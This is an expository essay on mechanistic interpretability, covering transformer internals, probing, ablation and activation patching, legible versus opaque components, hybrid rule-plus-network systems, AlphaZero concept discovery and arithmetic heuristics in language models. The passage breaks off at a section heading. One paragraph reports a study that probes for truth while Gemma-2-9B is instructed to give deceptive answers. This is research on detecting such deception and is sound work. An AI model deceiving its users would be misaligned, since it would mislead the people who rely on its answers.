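# Legible rules and opaque components in trained AI models

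## Trained networks and the tools for looking inside them

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output by doing arithmetic with a large set of stored numbers, called weights. The networks behind today's chatbots have billions of them. Nobody chose these numbers by hand, and a person who reads them learns almost nothing about why the program gives one answer rather than another. Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to recover the procedure that the weights encode. In some networks, researchers have found rules short enough to write on an index card and test, but those networks also contain a great deal of arithmetic that nobody can yet describe.

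The procedure is unknown because the weights come from training. Programmers start a network with random weights, feed it examples, and compute a loss, a single number that measures how far the output is from the desired output. A language model predicts the next piece of a text, and its usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that actually followed. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of about 1.39, and 0.5 gives about 0.69. The training program then calculates, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and shifts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. After many repetitions, the network predicts well.

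Nobody writes down a method for finishing sentences during training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that people specify how a model learns but leave open what it learns. It also points out that two models with identical outputs may compute them differently, one by a general method and the other by a brittle shortcut, so a low loss does not show which of the two the training produced. Developers can build a capable system without knowing which method it learned. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by some thirty researchers in the field, reports that in almost all cases they do not know.

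### One pass through a transformer

Most large language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in a table of weights. The vector has a few hundred entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. It is the starting value of the residual stream, a running sum that the model keeps for each position in the text. Each layer takes the running sum as its input and adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself and the layers affect one another only through it.

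The layers come in pairs. The first in each pair is an attention layer, which moves information between positions. It consists of several attention heads that run in parallel. For each position, a head scores that position and every earlier one, turns the scores into proportions that add up to one, and mixes information from those positions in those proportions. In the prompt "The Colosseum is in", a head can bring information from the position of "Colosseum" to the position of the final word. Each head handles only a narrow slice of the stream, often 64 or 128 numbers wide.

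The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer comes next and processes each position separately. Each of its units, called neurons, multiplies every entry of the residual stream at that position by a weight, adds up the products, and applies a simple function to the total. In the original transformer, this function replaces negative totals with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. A second set of weights turns the whole layer's activations into one vector, which is added to the residual stream. Researchers also use "activations" more loosely for any of the intermediate numbers in a pass, including the residual stream. Activations change from one input to the next, while the weights stay the same.

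Leaving aside some rescaling steps, the residual stream at one position after n pairs of layers is

hₙ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₙ + mₙ)

where h₀ is the token's starting vector, and a and m are the outputs of the attention and MLP layers. A last table of weights converts the final sum into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the logits into probabilities. A model that completes the Colosseum prompt correctly has a higher logit for "Rome" than for "Paris".

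Because the stream is a sum, one can split a logit into contributions from each term. The first term is easy to understand. A transformer with no layers can predict the next token only from the present one, so it learns pairs, such as "Barack" raising the score of "Obama". The later terms are much harder to understand, partly because so many neurons share the stream. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has entries. Elhage and Nanda's group calculated that, halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already added to the stream outnumber its entries by about 100 to 1.

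### Features, circuits and neurons with several meanings

A feature is a pattern in a network's activations that represents something recognisable in the input or output. It may be the activation of a single neuron, but more generally it is a direction, meaning a weighted combination of many activations. The feature is strong when the activations align with that direction.

The clearest early cases come from image classifiers. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described a family of neurons in the network InceptionV1 that respond to curved edges, each at its own angle. When they rotated a picture, the activation of one neuron faded and that of its neighbour in the family rose. They also set the weights of replacement neurons by hand, following their own account of how curve detection works, and the replacements largely behaved like the originals. This check is demanding,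 but it could still have missed a rare second trigger for the same neurons.

Researchers have not agreed on an exact definition of "feature". Barez and colleagues count a pattern as a feature only if changing it changes the associated behaviour. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three working definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition* and tentatively favoured one.

A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that together carry out one task. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) gives a complete small example. A Python string must close with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. In a model trained on Python code, two neurons in the first MLP layer convert the opening mark into two signals, one for the presence of any quotation mark and one for its type. A much later attention head copies the type to the end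 of the string, and the model predicts the matching mark. When OpenAI's researchers removed everything else from the model, the circuit still did the task. When they instead deleted the circuit's few connections, the model failed. They had made the circuit easier to find by training the model with most of its weights forced to zero, which left far fewer connections than in an ordinary network, where each neuron connects to thousands of others.

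Many neurons are polysemantic, which means that they have no single meaning. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and Olah and colleagues found no subtle property that the three share. Polysemantic neurons quickly make circuits hard to read. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which nobody can examine separately.

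According to the superposition hypothesis, a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving the features directions that overlap slightly. Each feature is absent from most inputs, so two overlapping features rarely occur together, and the interference between them stays tolerable. Each neuron then takes part in several unrelated features. Researchers disagree about how far this explains real models, and a later section covers that dispute.

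### Probing, ablation and patching

Suppose someone wants to know whether a language model's activations contain a person's year of birth. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) sets up this case in Llama-2-7B, a model from Meta with seven billion weights. The activations in question are the residual stream at the last token of the person's name, at layer 8, a vector h of 4,096 numbers. A linear probe is a simple formula fitted to such vectors:

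estimated year = w · h + b

Here w is a list of 4,096 new weights and b is a constant. A fitting program chooses both so that the estimates match the known birth years of many people, while the language model stays unchanged. If the estimates are also good for people outside the fitting data, then the year can be recovered from the activations. A probe with so many adjustable numbers can also fit chance patterns in the data. For probes that sort inputs into classes, Barez and colleagues recommend comparing the probe with a second one trained on random labels. Only the margin between the two accuracies counts as evidence that the activations contain the property.

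Ablation means switching off or replacing part of a network to see what changes. *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (2023) applies it to a model with 70 million weights. The paper first uses a probe to find neurons that distinguish German from English, based on 10,000 activation values from text in each language. It then fixes such a neuron at its average value on English text, whatever the input, and measures how much the loss rises. If the loss rises on German text, the model's predictions there depended on the neuron.

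Setting the activation to zero is a cruder alternative because zero has no special meaning for most activations. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) regard the average as slightly more principled in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. A comparison group also matters, since damaging any part of a network may do some harm. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) includes randomly selected neurons in its comparison. Zeroing the neurons tied to a culture worsened predictions on text from that culture more than zeroing any other group did.

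Activation patching is more selective. Heimersheim and Nanda explain it with two prompts, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves the output of one component, such as an MLP layer. The experimenter then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt, replacing that layer's output with the saved one and letting the rest of the pass continue as usual. If the logit for "Paris" goes up and the logit for "Rome" goes down, the layer carried information about which landmark the prompt named. Repeating this for each layer shows where that information matters.

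An ablation at the same place would have removed everything the layer contributed, including whatever depends on the prompt being in English or being about a location. The patch leaves those contributions alone because the two prompts have these features in common. If the experimenter uses saved activations from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt, the same procedure locates where the network represents the prompt's language and leaves the landmark unchanged. However, patching can't identify parts that treat both prompts alike, such as one that makes the answer a place name.

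The direction of copying also matters. Putting activations from an altered prompt into the original run tests whether the original activations were necessary for the answer. Putting the original activations into the altered run tests whether they are sufficient to bring the answer back. Activations can pass one test and fail the other. If a later part of the network needs signals from both A and B, corrupting A alone breaks the answer, but restoring A alone does not bring it back. If either signal is enough, restoring A alone brings the answer back, but corrupting A alone does not break it.

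### Why a successful probe does not show cause

A probe does not change the model. It shows that a property and the activations vary together, but later layers may not use that information. Ablation and patching change the activations while everything else in the run starts out the same, so any change in the output must come from the intervention.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, show that probing and patching can point to different layers. They trained a 12-layer transformer to count black shapes in simple images, using small squares of the image in place of tokens. In the last layers, a probe on the squares that contained a shape recovered the total count with more than 90 percent accuracy, yet patching those squares did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly, but copying the activations of one shape from a two-shape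 image into an image with that shape alone changed the answer from one to two. They saw the same pattern across 20 image pairs. This is a toy task, but it provides a counterexample in both directions, and anyone relying on the probe to find where these activations affect the answer would have picked the wrong layers.

The gap looks less absolute in a full-sized language model. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that detects whether a statement is true from the activations of Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model, instructed to deceive, answers "True" or "False". They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool for splitting activations into features, and ranked the features in two ways, by their weight in the probe and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Twelve features appeared in the top hundred of both rankings. Ablating these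 shared features flipped the answer for 13 to 27 percent of the statements, depending on how many were removed. Ablating features that only the probe relied on flipped 6 percent, and ablating random ones flipped 1 percent. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the statements and tested on the other half, the order held, but the difference between shared and probe-only features shrank to about 12 percent against 8.5. The probe's own features therefore had some influence on the answer, but the probe's accuracy could not have shown how much.

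Interventions can also miss things. Some networks contain backup heads, which do little until another head fails and then take over part of its work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup made up for about 70 percent of the loss, so the ablated part looked far less important than it was. Finding no effect is therefore weak evidence that a part does nothing. Even when an intervention does have an effect, it shows only that the part matters for the inputs tested, not what the part computes.

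### Access and understanding

The operations described here assume that a researcher can inspect every weight, record every activation, and rerun the same input with a single number changed, which no one can do with a living brain. Elhage and Nanda's group compares understanding a network to reconstructing readable source code from a compiled program, the raw instructions that a machine executes. Unlike a compiled program, however, a trained network never had source code, and some parts of it may have no short description to recover. Large parts of the computation remain unexplained even in the small models that OpenAI trained to be easy to read.

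A company can have all of a model's weights without knowing what they do or whether the model will behave the same way next month on inputs nobody has tried. How much of such a model can people describe with rules they can check, and what can they justifiably conclude about the model while the rest has no description?

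## What counts as legible, what counts as opaque, and how the two combine

People have to define what it means to understand a model before they can measure how much of it they understand. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that researchers called models interpretable without defining the word and seemed to mean different things by it. Some meant that a person could work through the whole model by hand, which Lipton calls simulatability. Others meant that each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning (decomposability), or that mathematicians can prove how the training procedure will behave (algorithmic transparency). A model can have one of these properties and lack another. For example, mathematicians understand how training a linear formula works, but no one can keep the trained formula in mind if it has 10,000 inputs.

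### Four tests for a legible rule

A legible rule is a part of a model's computation that passes four tests: a person can state it briefly, a person can follow it, it predicts what the model does on new inputs, and intervening on the model confirms it. If any test were dropped, the definition would include things that nobody would want to call an explanation.

If a legible description didn't have to be brief, every network would be legible. The complete list of a network's weights is the network, so it perfectly predicts the outputs and the result of every intervention. A patient person could even follow it one multiplication at a time. The list fails only the brevity requirement, because it is no shorter than the network it describes.

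New inputs matter because people can find a pattern in almost any set of examples. Suppose a researcher reads the 50 passages that activate a neuron most strongly and labels the neuron "legal language". The label fits those passages because the researcher chose it to fit them. Only passages the researcher has not seen can show whether the neuron responds to contracts and stays inactive on poetry.

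Intervention distinguishes a rule that the model uses from a pattern that merely accompanies its output, such as the count that a probe could read in the last layers of Huang and Chang's model. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel gives the example of a classic political science model, which predicts that the party in power will win re-election if the economy is strong. The correlation is fairly robust, but it leaves out the process that connects the economy to the votes. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, regard support for intervention as a main virtue of mechanistic explanations, which identify the parts to change to get different behaviour.

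A rule can be short and still be hard for a person to follow. The one-line rule "When direction 3,417 exceeds 0.2, add 1.5 to direction 88" might predict the model perfectly and hold up under every intervention, but a reader can't understand it until somebody finds out what the two directions stand for. Other short rules take too long to carry out, such as an instruction to apply a small table a billion times. Lipton's strictest notion of transparency therefore requires that a person can step through the calculation in reasonable time. How long is reasonable is subjective, but Lipton points out that human abilities are limited enough that people can disagree by only a few orders of magnitude.

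The circuit for closing quotation marks comes close to passing all four tests. Its rule fits in one sentence (copy the type of the opening mark to the end of the string) and predicts the output for any new string. Deleting the circuit's few connections makes the model fail at the task, and a child could apply the rule. Most findings are less clear because a rule can pass each test to a different degree, and researchers have not agreed on cut-offs. For example, one proposed rule may hold for 99 percent of new inputs and another for 80 percent.

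A legible rule can still be bad, but an overseer who can read it is at least able to object. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. This matched the data, because hospitals had treated asthmatic patients more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to treat first, those patients would have received less care.

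Reading a single weight can also mislead. In another of Lipton's examples, the sign of the weight linking vaccination to flu risk depends on whether the model also has inputs for old age and infancy. Someone who correctly reads a positive weight as "vaccination raises the risk" might therefore misunderstand what the model has learned about vaccines.

### Four senses of "opaque"

An opaque component is a part of the computation for which no short, tested description is available. The usual starting point in philosophy is *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008), which defines opacity relative to a person and a time. A process is opaque to someone at a given time if they do not then know all the elements of it that bear on whether its result is justified. It is essentially opaque to them if a being of their kind could never know all those elements. Humphreys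 was writing about scientific simulations, which are so fast and complex that no person or group can reproduce the computation in practice. Creel objects that the obstacle is the number of steps and the way they interact, not their speed. Even a simple sum on a modern computer happens too fast to watch, but a programmer can inspect the record afterwards.

For an overseer, it matters why a component has no description. Some parts of a network are opaque only because nobody has studied them. This was true of the curve detectors in InceptionV1 until researchers examined them and found that they follow a simple rule. A large model has so many neurons that most may stay unexamined simply because researchers lack the time, so the number of unexamined neurons is a poor measure of how hard they would be to understand.

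Other parts are hard to describe because they are involved in several functions at once, like the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Creel discusses a similar problem in climate models, which programmers extend module by module and then patch until the model runs. These patches, called kludges, have no theoretical motive, so nobody can say what they contribute to the model's account of the climate. Researchers can try to divide a network's computation differently, for example into directions instead of neurons. Williams and colleagues doubt that any network has a single correct division, and would judge each division by how well it supports prediction and intervention.

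A model can be too large for a person to follow even when every part of it is clear. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) points out that a person cannot work out a model's decision by thought alone when it has a very large number of simple rules. Lipton concludes that a long list of rules or a deep decision tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. More reading does not help much here, but a higher-level description might. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg's example of a computer that follows every molecule in a glass of water. The computer would produce a huge amount of tape, and it is hard to see how anyone would recognise turbulence or temperature in it.

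A part may also compute one compact thing using concepts that people don't have. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) looked for familiar chess concepts, such as control of the centre, in a transformer with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level. The early layers encoded these concepts with up to 85 percent accuracy. In the deeper layers, which drive the strong play, accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 percent, and Lomasov and colleagues describe the representations there as alien. The drop in accuracy alone doesn't establish that, because a network could discard a familiar concept once later layers no longer need it, or store it in a form that the method cannot read. Finding a non-human concept would be stronger evidence.

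A part can be opaque in several of these senses, and study can move it from one to another. For example, a neuron that was opaque because no one had examined it may turn out to have five meanings. Philosophers also disagree about whether opacity always depends on what people know. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, finds Humphreys' definition too narrow and treats opacity as a system's disposition to resist knowledge and understanding. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in machine learning does not come from the limits of the person studying the system. This seems right for tangled parts, since a neuron that serves five functions does so no matter who examines it, but wrong for parts that are merely unexamined.

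### Logic gates

A NAND gate takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 0 only if both are 1. Few rules are more legible, and engineers can build all the logic of a digital computer from such gates. Yet someone who had only the wiring diagram of a billion of them would not know whether the machine played chess or calculated taxes. A system can therefore be opaque even when every part of it is legible. Some people believe that a neural network is just a collection of simple heuristics. Even if they are right, the collection as a whole might be too hard for anyone to understand.

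Grouping the gates can change this. Nine NAND gates are enough to add two binary digits and a carry from the previous column. A chain of 64 such groups, 576 gates in all, adds two 64-digit binary numbers. Someone who recognises the groups can replace 576 statements about gates with "this part adds", and use that shorter statement to predict sums that nobody has tried. An engineer can confirm it by forcing the carry into column k from 0 to 1, counting columns from zero, which should raise the result by exactly 2ᵏ. The useful legible rule in this case describes the chain as a whole. Engineers know where the groups are because they designed them, whereas training produces weights without such a plan.

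Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency that are useful here. A system has functional transparency if people know which algorithm it carries out ("it adds"), and structural transparency if they know how its parts carry out that algorithm. It has run transparency if they know what happened on one occasion, on a particular machine with particular data. For example, cosmic rays can flip digits stored in a telescope on a balloon, and reading the code would not reveal it. Creel argues that people can have any one of these kinds of transparency without the others. In a small neural network, someone can trace every neuron's response to a picture and correctly predict the classification without knowing why the network classifies pictures as it does.

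### A lookup table with a million entries

Suppose a program answers questions about pairs of numbers from 0 to 999 by looking up each pair in a table. Anyone can follow a single lookup, but the table has a million entries, too many for a person to take in as a whole. Lipton notes the same gap in decision trees, where the whole model may grow much faster than the path any one input takes through it. He suggests that simulatability has two versions, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work needed to produce a prediction.

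Whether the table is legible depends on its contents. If the entry for 417 and 892 is 371,964 and every other entry is also the product of its two inputs, "multiply" describes all million entries. If somebody filled the table with random numbers, no description is shorter than the table itself, and knowing 999,999 entries doesn't help predict the last one. Each entry is then a rule that covers one input in a million. Creel warns against treating such a traceable path as evidence about the system. A program would not count as transparent if its only understandable path were the one that immediately prints an error message.

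The random table is too large to hold in mind, but a person could still check every entry. At one second per entry, this would take about 278 hours, or roughly seven working weeks, and a team could do it in days. Checking every entry quickly becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. Twenty yes-or-no inputs give about a million combinations, and forty give about a trillion, which would take one reader some 35,000 years.

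### The chess concepts of AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find chess knowledge in the program that people lack, and to teach it to grandmasters (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*).

The researchers began with positions in which AlphaZero had compared possible continuations. For each position, they recorded the network's activations along the line of play AlphaZero preferred and along weaker lines it had rejected. They then searched for a vector that matched the activations more closely on the preferred line than on the rejected ones at every step, while having as few non-zero entries as possible. They treated such a vector as a candidate concept and kept it only if it was teachable and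 novel. A concept was teachable if a second AI agent improved at similar positions after seeing examples of it, and novel if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones.

In one example, White's queen and rook are ready to attack a weakened king, and most players would capture on that side of the board. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen to regroup on the other side. This is slow and relaxes the pressure, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring across the whole board, and admit that such labels oversimplify.

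In the first phase of the study with people, four of the world's top grandmasters, including current and former world champions, solved puzzles built on the concepts. In the second, they saw puzzles together with AlphaZero's solutions, and in the third they solved new puzzles built on the same concepts. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier report of the work, shows that their individual scores rose between the first and third phases from 0 to 42 percent, 33 to 58, 25 to 42, and 38 to 44. The average rose from 24 to about 46 percent.

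All four players improved, which is encouraging, but with so few players and puzzles, luck or simple practice could explain the improvement. The 2023 report also describes a case in which the learning failed. In an intervention test called concept amplification, the researchers strengthened a concept's vector inside the network and looked for the effect on play.

These concepts only partly fit the definition of a legible rule. The vector is compact, but no person can follow it. The grandmasters seem to have learned something from the examples, but nobody has stated it in a sentence that another player could apply. A player who finds AlphaZero's move may also have reached it differently from the network. Still, the study suggests that people may be able to learn concepts they lack today. Opacity in Humphreys' sense therefore depends very much on the person, since the concepts are now somewhat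 less opaque to four grandmasters but as opaque as before to nearly everyone else.

### Rules for some inputs, a black box for the rest

Real systems can contain legible and opaque computation together, and it makes a difference how the two are joined. The simplest arrangement is a mixture by input, in which rules decide the cases that they cover and an opaque model, or black box, decides the others:

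f(x) = r(x) if a rule covers x, and f(x) = b(x) otherwise

In *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute*, Wang (2019) built systems of this kind, called Hybrid Rule Sets, and compared them to a hospital where a nurse or a resident handles textbook symptoms and experienced doctors see the unusual patients. One system predicts heart disease if a patient is under 35 with a maximum heart rate of at least 178, or meets three conditions on cholesterol, a heart scan and the number of affected vessels. If neither rule applies, it predicts no disease for patients over 40 whose chest pain is not of one particular type. A black box makes the prediction for all remaining patients.

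Wang defines the transparency of such a system as the share of cases that the rules decide. In other words, it is the rules' coverage. The training program looks for the set of rules that makes this quantity as small as possible:

error rate + θ₁ × (number of rules) − θ₂ × transparency

The constant θ₁ sets the penalty for each rule, and θ₂ sets the reward for coverage. The rules cover every case if θ₂ is large enough, while a large enough θ₁ eliminates the rules and leaves only the black box. Wang also proves that the best rule set never contains a disease-predicting rule that covers fewer than θ₁N of the N training cases. With θ₁ at 0.01 and 1,000 patients, each such rule must cover at least ten patients, which prevents the system from filling up with rules that fit only individual patients.

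Wang and Lin (2019), in *Hybrid Predictive Model*, extended the method to linear formulas and plotted accuracy against transparency. A pure black box has transparency 0, a pure rule set has transparency 1, and the hybrids fall in between. Wang and Lin expected simple rules to do as well as a complicated model, or nearly as well, on some inputs.

A made-up case shows what transparency costs. A bank has 1,000 loan applications. Its rules decide 700 of them and make 70 errors, where the black box would have made 63 on the same 700. Transparency is 700/1,000 = 0.7. The black box decides the other 300 in either case, so its errors there, E, cancel out:

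(70 + E)/1,000 − (63 + E)/1,000 = 0.007

The bank loses 0.7 percentage points of accuracy. If E is 45, for example, accuracy falls from 89.2 to 88.5 percent. Under Wang's formula, ignoring the penalty for rules, the trade is worthwhile if 0.7 × θ₂ > 0.007, or θ₂ > 0.01. The bank would have to value one percentage point of transparency at more than 0.01 percentage points of accuracy.

The rules make seven more errors than the black box, but the two may fail on different applicants. If all 63 of the black box's errors are among the rules' 70, the two disagree about only seven applications, but if they share no errors, they disagree about 133. An applicant may therefore get a different decision from the hybrid even though the total number of errors barely changes.

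The bank can give the exact reason for each of the 700 decisions, because the rule made them. Wang contrasts this with explainers, separate programs that approximate a black box after the fact and can produce different explanations for the same prediction. The hybrid avoids this problem by using the rule in place of the black box on those cases, so it does not explain how the black box works. The other 300 applications are as opaque as before and are likely to be the difficult ones. The transparency score of 0.7 weights every case equally, while an overseer may worry mostly about a few.

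### Rules plus a correction

In a mixture by addition, the rules and the opaque part both contribute to the same prediction. Bauerschmidt, Valera and Vreeken (2026), in *What Comes Next and Why*, published in October, present a system called RUNES that predicts the next event in a sequence, such as a customer's next purchase. One rule might be that a customer who bought a computer case 1 to 43 days ago and a processor 2 to 21 days ago will probably buy a motherboard or a power supply next. Apart from a fixed baseline, the score for event k is

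sₖ(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ(x) oⱼₖ + gₖ(x)

where aⱼ(x) is 1 if rule j applies and 0 if it does not, oⱼₖ is the amount that rule j adds to event k, and gₖ(x) comes from a residual network, in this case a transformer. The usual formula then turns the scores into probabilities.

Suppose the active rules give the motherboard a score of 2.0 and the power supply 1.2, and the residual network subtracts 0.5 from the motherboard's score and adds 0.9 to the power supply's. The totals are 1.5 and 2.1, so the system predicts the power supply. A user can see that the rules alone would have predicted the motherboard and how much the network changed each score, but not why it made those changes.

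Bauerschmidt and colleagues train the parts in order. They first train the rules alone, then freeze them and train the residual network on whatever error is left. If they trained both together, the more flexible network could take over work that the rules might have done. They tested the result on five sets of real data:

| Data | Number of rules | Accuracy of rules alone (%) | Accuracy with residual network (%) | Accuracy of a transformer alone (%) |
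|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holidays | 26 | 97.57 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Chorales | 33 | 21.00 | 37.00 | 39.35 |
| Commits | 51 | 19.60 | 18.31 | 20.10 |
| Rolling Mill | 77 | 34.13 | 70.44 | 71.24 |
| Amazon | 42 | 6.53 | 17.55 | 17.61 |

The residual network made predictions slightly worse on Commits but improved them on the other four, and Bauerschmidt and colleagues averaged over those four to see which predictions it helped. At least one rule applied to 64 percent of the predictions. In 17 percent of these cases, the residual network corrected a wrong prediction by the rules, and in 3 percent it spoiled a correct one. Where no rule applied and the rule network used only its baseline, the residual network corrected 36 percent of predictions and again spoiled 3 percent. It is therefore most useful where no rule applies, but it also helps considerably where one does.

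The size of a correction also helps indicate whether it is right. On Rolling Mill, when a rule applied and the residual network changed the prediction, large changes to the probabilities were rarely mistakes, but small ones often were. Bauerschmidt and colleagues suggest keeping the rules' answer when the change is small, though this causes some errors, and treating a large change as a sign that the rules are probably wrong.

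They also say that the rules can explain a substantial fraction of cases, since some rule applies in 64 percent of them. But a rule can apply in RUNES and still have little to do with the outcome, whereas a rule that covers a case in a Hybrid Rule Set decides it. Some rule applies to 88 percent of the Rolling Mill predictions, yet the rules alone get 34 percent right and the full system gets 70 percent, so much of the accuracy there must come from the opaque component.

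Using more rules can improve accuracy, but the model would not obviously stay legible. Bauerschmidt and colleagues also tried XGBoost, a standard method that adds up many decision trees. On the Amazon data, it reached 15.37 percent accuracy, well above the 42 rules alone, but its trees amount to about 5.1 million rules. Each condition is written out in full, but there are too many for anyone to read.

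### One stage feeding another

Legible and opaque computation can also follow one another:

f(x) = r(b(x)) or f(x) = b(r(x))

In a simple combination of opaque and legible parts, a trained network classifies a medical scan as showing a tumour or not, and a written rule then determines the treatment. AlphaZero is more elaborate because the two parts interact repeatedly. Programmers wrote the search procedure that explores possible moves, and a trained network evaluates the positions the search reaches.

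When the opaque stage comes first, the rule is only as legible as its inputs. Even a clearly worded rule such as "operate if there is a tumour" acts on whatever the network has learned to report as a tumour, which might include a mark left by one hospital's scanner. Lipton makes a related point about decomposability, which requires meaningful inputs and so rules out models whose inputs are anonymous or heavily engineered.

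When the legible stage comes first, people understand less about the decision but can set limits on it. For example, if a written rule deletes the postcode from every loan application before the network receives it, the network cannot use the postcode directly. It may still infer much the same information from other entries, because the rule does not control how the network uses the rest of the application.

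### A rule set that imitates a network

All of these mixtures contain the rules they display, but a rule set can also stand outside a network and copy its behaviour. In *NeuroRule* (September 2026), Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen trained small networks on three medical datasets, then used a genetic algorithm to produce rules that match the networks' outputs. The algorithm repeatedly mutates and recombines candidates and keeps the best. Each candidate's score was the share of cases on which it gave the same answer as the network, whether or not that answer was correct.

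The rules can be very short. When Kodavanti and colleagues also rewarded conciseness, the rule sets for one version of the breast cancer data averaged 1.5 conditions, compared with about 39 without the reward. The rules classified 94.7 percent of ordinary test cases correctly, while the network classified all of them correctly. On patients with extreme measurements, which the network had not seen in training, the rules were correct 92.5 percent of the time and the network 75.9 percent.

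The result on extreme cases is impressive as a way to get a good diagnostic tool, but it counts against Kodavanti and colleagues' conclusion that their method makes black-box networks explainable. They take the result as a sign that the rules captured general principles. However, there are only two possible diagnoses, so if one model is right in 92.5 percent of cases and the other in 75.9 percent, they must disagree on at least 16.6 percent. An overseer who used the rules to predict the network's diagnoses of these unusual patients would be wrong at least that often, and many of the errors would involve patients whom the network misdiagnosed.

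In a further experiment, Kodavanti and colleagues generated random inputs, recorded the network's answers, and evolved rules from those alone. These rules were less accurate on real patients, and the researchers suspect that they had copied the network's mistakes in regions where it had seen little data. If so, the same copying that made the rules less accurate also made them a more faithful description of the network.

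The rule set that imitates the network is short, and a person can follow it. It predicts the network's behavior tolerably well on familiar inputs and poorly on unfamiliar ones. Researchers cannot confirm it by intervening on the network, because its conditions do not correspond to any identified part of the network. A rule set like this can usefully replace the network, but it does not turn any of the network's own computation into a legible rule.

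In Hybrid Rule Sets and RUNES, the designers decided where the rules end and the black box begins, and anyone can look up that boundary. An ordinary trained network could contain all three forms of mixture at once, because its layers feed one another, each layer adds its output to a running sum, and many of its neurons are active only on certain inputs. But it has no label showing which forms it contains, or whether it contains any legible rules.

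## Networks that solve tasks with many simple rules

Arithmetic is a convenient place to look for rules inside an ordinary language model, because experimenters can generate any number of sums and know the right answer to each. They can also compare the model with the general method taught in schools, which is to work from right to left and carry. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found something between a general method like this and memorised answers. Thousands of neurons each apply a crude rule about the numbers in the prompt, and their combined output is usually right.

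### From whole layers to single neurons

Nikankin and colleagues studied four models, mainly Llama3-8B, a model from Meta with eight billion weights. Every prompt had four tokens, such as "226 - 68 =". Llama3-8B has a single token for each number up to 1,000, so it must produce the whole answer in one step. The researchers used 100 prompts for each of the four basic operations and kept only those the model answered correctly.

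They first used activation patching, replacing the output of one attention head or MLP layer at a time with its output on another, randomly chosen prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and looked for replacements that shifted the answer from 158 towards 38. A few attention heads copied the numbers and the operator to the final position, and MLP layers in the second half of the model then produced the answer there. A linear probe could read the answer accurately only at that position, and only from layer 16 onwards.

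To check this circuit, the researchers replaced everything outside it with average activations and computed its faithfulness:

F = (L_circuit − L_none) / (L_full − L_none)

Here L is the logit of the correct answer divided by the largest logit of any token, and "none" means that every component is set to its average. The circuit scored 0.96 on average. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that it accounts for 96 percent of the model's performance, but this score does not mean that it gets 96 percent of the answers right. If the circuit's L on some prompt is 0.98, another token has a higher logit and the circuit gives a wrong answer.

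They then patched the MLP neurons one at a time. About 200 neurons per layer (1.5 percent) were enough for high faithfulness. For each operation, roughly 45 percent of the important neurons were important only for that operation.

### Sorting the neurons

The researchers plotted each important neuron's activation for every pair of numbers. Many plots showed regular bands or grids. For example, one neuron in layer 24 is highly active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to only one of the two numbers and seem to prepare information for later layers.

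The researchers used these plots to list types of heuristics, including ranges, remainders, digit patterns and pairs of identical numbers. A program compared the prompts that activated a neuron most with the prompts that each rule should cover, and labelled the neuron if the overlap exceeded 60 percent. It labelled 91 percent of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation. This threshold is lenient, since a neuron can be labelled even if it doesn't respond strongly to many of the prompts that its rule covers. Nikankin and colleagues also admit that the types are ones people easily recognise.

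One protection against this bias is to write down the rival explanations before examining the model's internals. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) does this for comparisons of quantities. It derives several candidate rules from the task, including the correct one, and measures how well each predicts the model's answers and the effects of interventions. As the title indicates, the heuristics again predicted best.

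### How partial rules add up to 158

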